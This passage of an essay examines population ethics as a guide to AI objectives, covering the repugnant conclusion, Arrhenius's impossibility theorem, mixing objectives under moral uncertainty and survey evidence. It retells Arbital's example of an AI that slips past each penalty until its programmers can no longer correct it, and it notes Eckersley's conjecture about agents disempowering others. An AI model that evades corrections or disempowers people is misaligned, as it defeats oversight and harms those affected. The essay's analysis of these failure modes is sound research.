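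The reply works less well if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every possible experience infinitely often. On the simplest version of the view, the whole landscape is then fully lit and nothing anyone does can make the world better. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards representing intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An additional happy life would then still add an infinitely small amount of light, enough to break ties between options. Those tie-breaks alone would guide an optimizer in such a universe, and some of them depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice.

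## Why each correction produces another extreme

Critical-level, average and variable-value objectives each correct a fault of the total view, but each has another unwanted maximum. Two general claims might explain this pattern. Yudkowsky holds that when we patch an objective to exclude one bad maximum, the new maximum is usually bad too. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions.

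### Patches

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the claim about patches with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. After they penalize every such drug, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and later to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Finally, when the programmers can no longer correct it, it finds that it can alter brains to produce their own opiates. Each time, the best remaining option is very similar to the penalized one and barely avoids the penalty.

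Patches to a total-welfare objective can fail in the same way. In the running example, the optimizer creates 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds at level 0.0001. Suppose the author adds a rule that worthwhile lives below level 0.0005 count for nothing. The optimizer then creates 6.7 × 10¹⁵ small minds at exactly 0.0005. If the author raises the threshold to 0.001, humans become the better use of resources, and the optimizer creates 368 billion of them at level 1. If the author finds level 1 too low and raises the threshold to 3, the optimizer creates 50 billion humans at exactly level 3. An optimizer that could also design minds of intermediate size might already have found one that just reaches 0.001.

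According to Arbital, we should expect this problem when the AI chooses options for their consequences, when there are too many kinds of options for anyone to describe everything similar to a bad one, and when the programmers can't specify exactly what they value. Nobody can check every possible mind the way someone could check every remaining square after forbidding a tic-tac-toe program to play in the centre.

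The entry's evidence is that people often respond to a new law by finding the nearest thing that is still legal. A commenter named Paul agrees that penalizing bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed", so he doubts that sensible developers will try it. He takes the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicit objective at all.

### Arrhenius's theorem

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) first discusses repairs that fail. Ng's version of the variable-value view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can count the mere addition of worthwhile lives as a loss. Sider's geometrism never counts such an addition as a loss, but it can favour inequality. Suppose each person's welfare counts for 90% as much as that of the next better-off person. Two people at level 10 then score 10 + 9 = 19. If one rises to 11.9 and the other falls to 8, the score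 rises to 11.9 + 7.2 = 19.1, although total welfare has fallen and the two are no longer equal. A critical-level view ranks these two worlds correctly but implies the sadistic conclusion.

Arrhenius went on to prove several theorems which show that such failures are unavoidable. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley presented two of them to AI researchers. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes the simpler one as a more compelling version of the mere addition paradox. It states that no complete and transitive ranking of populations satisfies all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

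1. **Quality:** there is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high welfare level, that is at least as good as any population of barely worthwhile lives.
2. **Dominance addition:** making everyone in a world better off and adding worthwhile lives does not make the world worse.
3. **Inequality aversion:** take any high, middle and low welfare level, and any population at the high level. There is some larger number of people at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
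4. **Egalitarian dominance:** if two worlds have the same number of people, and everyone in one of them is at the same level, which is higher than anyone's level in the other, then the equal world is better.

A ranking is complete if, for any two worlds, it either puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.

To see why the conditions conflict, let A be a population of the kind that Quality describes. Suppose it has a million people at level 100, and that levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. We can then reuse Huemer's A+ and construct two more worlds:

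| World | Population |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| A+ | the same million at 101, and 99 million at 1 |
| Z | 100 million people at 2 |
| Z+ | 100 million people at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that A+ is at least as good as A. Inequality aversion implies that Z is at least as good as A+ if the group at level 1 is large enough. A group of 99 million is just large enough on the total view, and we can make it larger for a ranking that requires more people. Egalitarian dominance implies that Z+ is better than Z, so Z+ is better than A. But Quality requires A to be at least as good as Z+, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

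The argument resembles Huemer's, but its conditions are weaker and therefore harder to reject. Inequality aversion doesn't require an equal distribution to be better whenever its total is higher, and Quality requires only one excellent population to be at least as good as every Z. Still, every complete and transitive objective violates at least one of the four conditions. The total view violates Quality. The average view, critical-level views and the standard variable-value views violate dominance addition, while geometrism and the Saturation View violate inequality aversion.

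Simon Knutsson considers all of Arrhenius's theorems irrelevant to views like his. Most of the theorems assume that making well-off people better off can compensate for someone else's negative welfare, and he thinks such trade-offs are immoral. None of the four conditions here involves negative welfare, so this objection doesn't affect the theorem above.

### Rankings and feasible worlds

Arrhenius's theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim to some extent. A patch often amounts to a new condition on the ranking, and the theorem shows that we can't keep adding plausible conditions forever. If a ranking meets three of the four conditions and we change it to meet the fourth, it will violate at least one of those three. This would be true even if the author had foreseen every possible world, whereas Yudkowsky's claim depends on the author's failure to foresee or describe something. His claim also covers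 faults that the theorem doesn't. None of the four conditions concerns variety, for example, so an author could be satisfied with how an objective handles all of them and still get a monoculture.

The comparison fails when the optimizer has to select a world rather than rank several. In the running example, it could build four worlds like those in the table. A could be a billion people at level 4.6, which takes a tenth of the resources. A+ would raise them to 4.7 and add 800 billion people at 0.01. Z would put that whole population at 0.02, and Z+ would put it at 0.03. The total view ranks Z+ above A, but it ranks ten billion people at level 4.6 above Z+, and 368 billion people at level 1 higher still. An optimizer that follows the total view would therefore never select Z+.

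The theorem doesn't show that a ranking's best feasible world must be bad. If only human lives are possible, a critical level of 3.6 violates dominance addition but still selects the ten billion people our author wanted.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) similarly argue, in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, that the conditions can all hold together if we restrict them to a bounded range of populations, and that policymakers may need nothing more. The ranking would not apply outside those bounds. This helps less with a powerful optimizer, whose range of options may keep growing. In Arbital's story, each new bad maximum appeared when the AI's options expanded.

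Eckersley doubts that even present systems avoid the problem by having limited options. Software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs between people's lifespan, quality of life and fertility. He thinks such small decisions can easily violate principles we care about, and that human feedback is only a partial safeguard because people often overlook these principles too.

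### Leaving some worlds unranked

Eckersley concludes that AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions with an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He argues that learning the objective from people wouldn't solve the problem, because human supervisors who judge one pair of worlds at a time will make choices that reflect the same conflict. He also thinks it would be irresponsible for developers to accept one of the unwelcome implications, as Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion, when the matter is so uncertain and people disagree so much about it.

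Eckersley suggests that a system could instead use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. If we leave only A and Z+ unranked, the other three comparisons still imply that Z+ is better than A. He proves that at least two pairs in the cycle must be unranked. We could, for example, leave A unranked against both A+ and Z+, as a critical range from 0 to 5 does.

He also suggests that a system could assign probabilities to the claim that one world is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison has a 25% or greater probability of being violated. For a cycle of n worlds, at least one comparison has a probability of 1/n or more.

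As with critical ranges, a system that has to act still needs a rule for unranked options. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, but considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing also leads to some world, and humans who make inconsistent choices may not be much help. If a fixed tie-breaking rule turns the partial ordering into a complete and transitive ranking, the theorem applies again.

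If the system has a probability that each action is best, it could draw at random from the actions that are sufficiently likely to be. Eckersley likes this rule because it doesn't systematically favour one objective. However, some choices are irreversible. If each draw has a 25% chance of permanently turning the world into Z, there is a 94% chance of this happening within ten independent draws. Another of his rules seems safer. Under it, the system takes the action most likely to be best only if it beats the second-best by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision.

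Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful agent with a certain and open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while an agent with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of those objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. The difference between the two agents depends largely on how the second handles its uncertainty. If it multiplies each objective by a probability and adds up the results, it has a single complete objective again.

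### Mixing objectives

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines a method that treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. The method ranks options by expected value, which is the average of the values that different theories give an option, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. An unlikely theory can then determine the choice if much more is at stake on that theory than on the others. Greaves and Ord argue that the total view tends to determine the choice when populations are large, even if it is unlikely to be true.

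Suppose we can add one person whose life is worth living but below the average. On the total view, adding her is a gain equal to her welfare, however many others exist, while on the average view it is a loss that approaches zero as the population grows. If we give the total view any positive probability, adding her has a higher expected value than not adding her once the population is large enough. Variable-value views are designed to do the opposite, moving closer to the average view as the population grows.

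In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity could settle 100,000 planets if present people accepted a 10% lower quality of life for a century. On their assumptions, the gain from settlement under the total view is a hundred million times the loss under a view that counts only people who already exist. Giving the total view a probability of just over one in a hundred million would therefore be enough to favour settlement.

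We can test a mixture on the running example, with weight 0.01 on the total view and 0.99 on the average view:

Score = 0.01 × total welfare + 0.99 × average welfare

When N people share the resources equally, this is (0.01N + 0.99) × w, and the maximum is at

w = 1 + 99/N

Since N is in the hundreds of billions, the last term is negligible. The optimizer creates 368 billion people at level 1, only about 99 fewer than under the total view alone. If small minds are possible, it creates 3.7 × 10¹⁷ of them and no humans, even though the average view has 99% of the weight and would by itself select one human.

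Reducing the total view's weight doesn't produce a compromise either. With humans only, the mixture selects at least 354 billion people if that weight is above about one in 14 billion. Below that, it selects one person who gets everything. No weight makes it select the ten billion people the author had in mind.

Greaves and Ord add that the dominant theory may be a critical-level view instead of the total view, because its stakes also grow without limit. Suppose the weights are 0.01 on the total view, 0.09 on a critical-level view with α = 3, and 0.9 on the average view. The total and critical-level views together act like a single critical-level view with α = 2.7. The optimizer then creates 25 billion people at level 3.7, but adding happy insects again counts as a loss.

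Greaves and Ord compare the most extreme cases to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. Expected-value reasoning seems to tell you to hand it over, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. They think this calls for a limited change to expected-value reasoning about ethics rather than rejecting it, because we still want to insure our homes against unlikely fires. They also suggest that an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least about 1% credence. A mixture with that weight is more like insurance than like the mugging, so it isn't easy to dismiss.

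### Matching the scales

The calculation above treats one unit of total welfare as equal in value to one unit of average welfare, but neither view implies this. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between four people at an average welfare of 50 and sixteen at an average of 25. With equal weights on the two views, the population of sixteen ranks higher, because the total rises by 200 and the average falls by only 25. But we could multiply every average by a million without changing how the average view ranks anything, and then the population of four would rank higher.

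We might match the scales using choices on which the views agree. The total and average views rank populations of the same size in the same way, so we could require that, in a population of ten billion, raising one person's welfare by one unit has the same value on both views. The average then counts for ten billion times as much as before, and an optimizer using the mixture with weights 0.01 and 0.99 selects a population of one person who has everything. But with a hundred times the resources, the optimizer selects 36 trillion people at level 1.03. Matching the scales this way only raises the population size at which the total view begins to dominate.

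A bounded method avoids this. We could score each view from 0, for a trillion neutral lives, to 1, for the feasible world it ranks highest. With weights 0.01 and 0.99, the optimizer again selects one person, and it still does so when resources grow, because the scales adjust. With equal weights, it selects 354 billion people at level 1.04. (The Saturation View is bounded in a different way, since it limits how good any world can be.)

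Greaves and Ord point out that such scales depend on which options are available. Suppose the weights are 0.495 on the total view and 0.505 on the average view. If only humans are possible, the optimizer creates 354 billion of them. If small minds also become possible, the best feasible total is a hundred times higher, so the 354 billion humans now score only about 0.01 on the total view's scale. The optimizer then gives everything to one human, so the possibility of small minds changes its choice even though it creates none.

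A bargaining method can multiply the views' scores instead of adding them. In a weighted version of the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, we measure how much each view gains over a fallback outcome, raise each gain to the power of that view's weight, and multiply the results. If the fallback is a trillion neutral lives and the total view has weight p, the score is

(total welfare)ᵖ × (average welfare)¹⁻ᵖ = Nᵖ × w

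Multiplying either view's scores by a constant no longer affects the selection, so we don't have to match the scales. The optimizer selects a welfare level of 1/p if that level is feasible. With p = 0.5, it creates 135 billion people at level 2, and with p = 0.22, about 11 billion at level 4.5. With p = 0.01, the level would be 100, but even one person with all the resources can't reach that, so the optimizer gives everything to one person. In an otherwise empty world, it creates small minds only if p is above about two thirds.

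This is close to what the author wanted, but someone still has to choose p and the fallback outcome. The score also still implies the repugnant conclusion as a claim about ranking, because Nᵖ grows without limit. It keeps Z from being the best feasible world here, but it doesn't escape the impossibility results, as Eckersley says of such combinations in general.

With 10¹⁹ past insects in the background population, adding small minds produces a higher total and a higher average than adding any number of humans, so the total and average views both favour small minds. Whatever the weights, neither a mixture of the two views nor a bargain between them would select a world in which the optimizer creates only humans.

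## Whether the repugnant conclusion is an error in the objective

Every correction so far assumes that an optimizer goes wrong when it fills the world with lives barely worth living. Someone who accepts the total view on reflection would say that nothing needs correcting, because the optimizer has found a better world than the objective's designers had thought of. The charge of edge instantiation depends on the fourth premise, that the selected world is not what the designers meant, so it matters whether people can accept the repugnant conclusion after thinking carefully about it.

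### Reasons to distrust the intuition

The main argument for accepting the conclusion is that our reaction to Z is poor evidence against it. Huemer holds that opponents rely on intuition alone, and that theories designed to avoid the conclusion have consequences even harder to believe. If we must revise some intuition, he considers the one against the conclusion among the best candidates.

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, list several ways the intuition might mislead us. We can't picture very large numbers of people, and we are bad at compounding small quantities. Suppose each life in Z contained a surplus of one happy hour. A trillion such lives would add up to a surplus of 114 million years of happiness, which is probably not what we imagine when we think of Z.

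We may also imagine ourselves living in the populations we compare, and prefer A because we would rather live there. Petersen describes how privileged people in Scandinavia might compare the lives in Z with their own very good lives and find Z repugnant. But some philosophers think the lives in Z may not be much worse than ours, in which case we overrate our own lives when we make this comparison.

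Another possible mistake is to think of a barely worthwhile life as a bad one. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found some evidence of this. In one experiment, they gave participants a happiness scale from −100 to 100 on which someone at 0 feels neither good nor bad, and later asked how such a person would feel. Of the 622 people they recruited, 159 answered incorrectly, and 96 of these thought that someone at 0 would feel extremely unhappy. Some may have read carelessly. But anyone who understands the scale that way will imagine Z's inhabitants in misery, and would be right to reject the world they imagine.

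The usual picture of Z may also include hardship that the total view doesn't require. *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post, points out that people tend to imagine toil at the edge of starvation because today the people who produce wealth are also the people whose lives matter. An optimizer could leave production to machines that feel nothing, and the beings it creates for their welfare might then be something like ecstatic shrimp.

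In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) argues that we may use the conclusion as evidence against the total view only if every instance of it seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. One possible example is Short-Lived Z, which Parfit found less repugnant than Drab Z.

This requirement looks too strict, since one false instance is enough to refute a universal claim. But Drab Z and Short-Lived Z can have exactly the same welfare levels, so if we recoil from only one of them, we must be reacting to something other than welfare. This discredits the reaction for someone who thinks only welfare matters, but someone who values music or friendship for its own sake can reply that the sum omits something important.

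### The joint statement

Zuber and colleagues are 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and Ng. They agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. As a group, they neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion, and they take no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid it.

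The signatories disagree about the reasons for this, and some of their reasons give little reassurance to someone designing an objective. One is that we should judge a theory mainly by feasible cases, and Z may not be feasible. But the worlds an optimizer could create may include the one with 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds from the running example.

We may have no concept of a life worth living that is independent of how we rank populations. If so, the repugnant conclusion is ill-defined. Someone who writes a total-welfare objective can't make this argument, because the formula needs a zero point, the welfare level above which a life is worth living.

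A third reason comes from person-affecting views, which judge a world by how it affects particular people. If A and Z contain entirely different people, and a barely worthwhile life is the best that anyone in Z could have had, such a view may give no reason to prefer A.

The statement is good evidence that experts consider the question open. It doesn't give an author who dislikes Z a reason to change her mind, and she could sign it.

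### Reasons to keep the intuition

Late in his career, Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake". Zuber and colleagues quote his explanation that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". He gave up a way of arguing against Z, which is different from accepting Z. In his 2016 paper, he was still trying to avoid the conclusion with his claim about the best things in life.

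Someone who accepts that claim doesn't need to picture a trillion lives, just as we don't need to imagine large quantities of even numbers to know that they never add up to an odd number. The judgement about Z could similarly concern the kind of life it contains. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the judgement, because many people choose Haydn's life over the oyster's even though either life would be their own.

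The arguments for the conclusion rely on intuitions too. We accept dominance addition because it seems obviously true, and Huemer applies it to a world with 99 million newcomers. A defender of Z has to explain why we should trust our judgement of the principle more than our judgement of the conclusion. The best answer is probably that we can understand why the principle holds without imagining the 99 million, but Parfit's followers can say the same about the value of the best things in life.

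### What lay people judge

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In the one closest to the repugnant conclusion, 213 Americans compared a civilization of 1,000 people at level 100 with larger civilizations at lower levels. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller civilization) to 7 (definitely the larger one), with 4 meaning that both were equally good. The researchers asked some of them to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. The average answers were as follows:

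| Larger civilization | Its total welfare (smaller = 1) | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 at level 90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at level 70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at level 50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at level 50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at level 50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

On average, participants accepted a fall from 100 to 90 in exchange for a hundred times as many people, but not a fall to 50, even for a million times as many. The experiment included no civilization at level 1, so it didn't test the repugnant conclusion itself, but Caviola and colleagues think people would probably reject that too.

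Increasing the larger civilization from 100,000 to a billion moved the average answer by less than 0.3. We would expect this if people can't grasp large numbers, but also if they think that no number of lives at 50 could make up for the loss of quality. A second group of 248 participants helps a little to tell these explanations apart. They made the same comparisons with negative levels, where everyone suffers. The same increase in numbers moved their average answer towards the civilization with less total suffering, by 0.7 among those who followed their gut reaction and by 1.0 among those who reflected. So participants did respond to the larger number when the people were unhappy, and innumeracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

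Reflection made the answers more favourable to total welfare, which gives Huemer some support. But the effect was small, and the average answer at level 50 still favoured the smaller civilization. A few minutes' thought in an online survey is also much less than philosophers mean by reflection.

Another experiment, with 482 participants, comes close to testing mere addition. One civilization had 1,000 people at level 100. The other had the same 1,000 and another 1,000 at level 10, who lived so far away that the two groups would never meet. The average answer favoured leaving out the second group, at 2.71 for gut reactions and 3.39 after reflection. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants tended to say it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than average.

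Participants who considered suffering populations tended to prefer 1,000 people at −100 together with 1,000 at −90 to the 1,000 at −100 alone, presumably because the addition raises the average. Yet when asked in general terms, they said that adding unhappy people is bad. An author can't easily cite such preferences as proof that Z is worse than A, because they also support an implication of the average view that almost every philosopher rejects.

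In *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022), 543 participants endorsed general principles of population ethics and judged particular cases. When the two conflicted, participants could withdraw the principle, revise their judgement of the case, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle than to revise their judgement, and they were less likely to endorse either of two versions of utilitarianism if they had seen the cases first. This suggests that many people would still object to Z after learning which principles lead to it, although keeping a judgement doesn't make it reliable.

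The evidence is still thin. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate the study by Caviola and colleagues. Reinstein, who summarized their evaluations, calls the study a strong start that needs follow-up. Bruers (2025), one of the evaluators, notes in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* that such surveys can hardly avoid framing effects and that some results seem to contradict one another. Some participants mentioned crowding in their comments, although the instructions had excluded it.

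### The endorsement test

Edge instantiation concerns whether an objective matches its designers' values, so we can test for it without settling whether Z is better than A. If the total view is true, a designer who abhors Z is mistaken about ethics, but an optimizer that produces Z has still done something she didn't intend. Likewise, a convinced totalist may get exactly the world she wanted even if the total view is false. To test for edge instantiation, we can ask whether the designers, fully informed about the world the optimizer would select, would still endorse it.

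The people who wrote the objective need to know what the lives in that world are like and what else the same resources could have produced. They should also have heard the arguments on both sides, since surprise alone doesn't show that an outcome conflicts with someone's values. They have to answer before the optimizer acts, because an agent that can redesign minds could otherwise make them approve of anything.

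*Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* proposes a similar test. Any optimizer will produce the simplest structure that is valuable under its objective, so if we are unhappy with that structure, we have chosen the wrong objective. The post also suggests replacing "barely worth living" with "barely meeting the criteria for me valuing them", which makes the conclusion sound almost trivial. One reader objects that the new phrase gives us no clear picture of the lives in question, which makes it too easy to approve of them. Another reader pictures them as tiny replicators that do nothing but have a great time, and calls the result "Happy Goo". This reader agrees that Happy Goo follows from the goal of maximizing happiness and takes that as a refutation of the goal. The test is therefore informative only if the people applying it consider a concrete description of the structure.

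The first case is an author who wanted to help people flourish and chose total welfare as a convenient measure. She had pictured ten billion people at welfare level 4.6. If the optimizer can create only humans, it selects 368 billion people at level 1. She might come to endorse this world if those lives turned out to be better than she had assumed. If the optimizer can also create small minds, it creates no humans, and she would almost certainly reject the result. In that case the fourth premise holds, and the outcome is edge instantiation even if Huemer is right about the ethics.

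John Q (2023) argues in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about how to distribute resources within a community, and that utility is a construct for comparing such distributions, not a quantity in people's heads that we can measure and add up. This diagnosis fits the author in the running example. If the community is fixed at ten billion people, her total-welfare objective gives each of them a hundred times the subsistence share, which puts them at level 4.6. This is exactly the world she had pictured, and her objective went wrong when the optimizer could also choose the population size.

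But fixing the population means someone else must decide how many people there should be and who belongs to the community. If the community also included 10¹⁹ insects with the small minds' welfare curve, the optimizer would give the insects nearly everything and leave each human with about a thousandth of what is needed for subsistence.

The convinced totalist, by contrast, rejects the fourth premise and regards the extreme world as a correct implication of the objective. If she understands her theory, she already knows that it ranks some Z above A, so learning that the optimizer can build a world of small minds gives her no reason to object. Sebo, who accepts the insect version of the conclusion in theory, is close to this position.

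Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion may still object to other things a total-welfare optimizer might do, however, such as creating a monoculture or replacing everyone now alive. The test applies to the whole selected world, so she has to endorse those features too. If several people wrote the objective and only some of them endorse the result, the test gives no single answer. Eckersley would take such disagreement as a reason not to give the system a complete ranking.

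### How a totalist's objective can still go wrong

Even a convinced totalist wants the optimizer to maximize actual welfare, but it maximizes whatever its formula counts as welfare. The difference matters most for lives the formula counts as barely worth living, because a small error can mean that they are not worth living.

Suppose the formula in the running example underestimates the resources a neutral life requires by a factor of e (about 2.72). The optimizer still creates 368 billion people and gives each of them 2.72 × c₀. The formula assigns them level 1, but each life is actually neutral, so total welfare is zero. If a neutral life really takes 4 × c₀, all 368 billion lives are worse than neutral. In that case, ten billion people with 100 × c₀ each would still be at level 3.2.

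Small minds carry a similar risk. They yield 100 times as much welfare per unit of resource as humans, if they have any welfare at all. An optimizer that maximizes expected welfare therefore chooses them whenever the chance that they have welfare is above 1%. At 2%, it would replace humanity with a world that has a 98% chance of containing no welfare. A totalist who accepts expected-value reasoning would have to approve of the gamble in advance, but she too would reject the result if she knew that the minds felt nothing.

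Searching through many designs makes such errors more likely. The optimizer picks the mind with the highest estimated welfare per unit of resource, and a design can rank first because it is efficient or because the formula overestimates its welfare. The second case would be edge instantiation by the totalist's own standards, and accepting the repugnant conclusion does not prevent it.

### Learning the objective from people's judgements

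Developers could try to avoid choosing a formula by training a system on people's comparisons of possible worlds, but the surveys suggest that the result would depend on how they ask. From the quick side-by-side comparisons in the study by Caviola and colleagues, a system might learn that adding slightly less miserable people improves a miserable population, but from the same people's answers to general questions, it would learn that this makes things worse. At least one of these objectives would fail the endorsement test, even though both came from the people who must endorse them.

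We also couldn't infer what a system would select from its answers to such questions. Training that rewards answers people find reasonable might lead a language model to answer that Z is worse than A, even if that judgement has no weight in the objective that guides its actions. To apply the test to an AI system, we would need to know which worlds its actions tend to bring about when it can choose among them.
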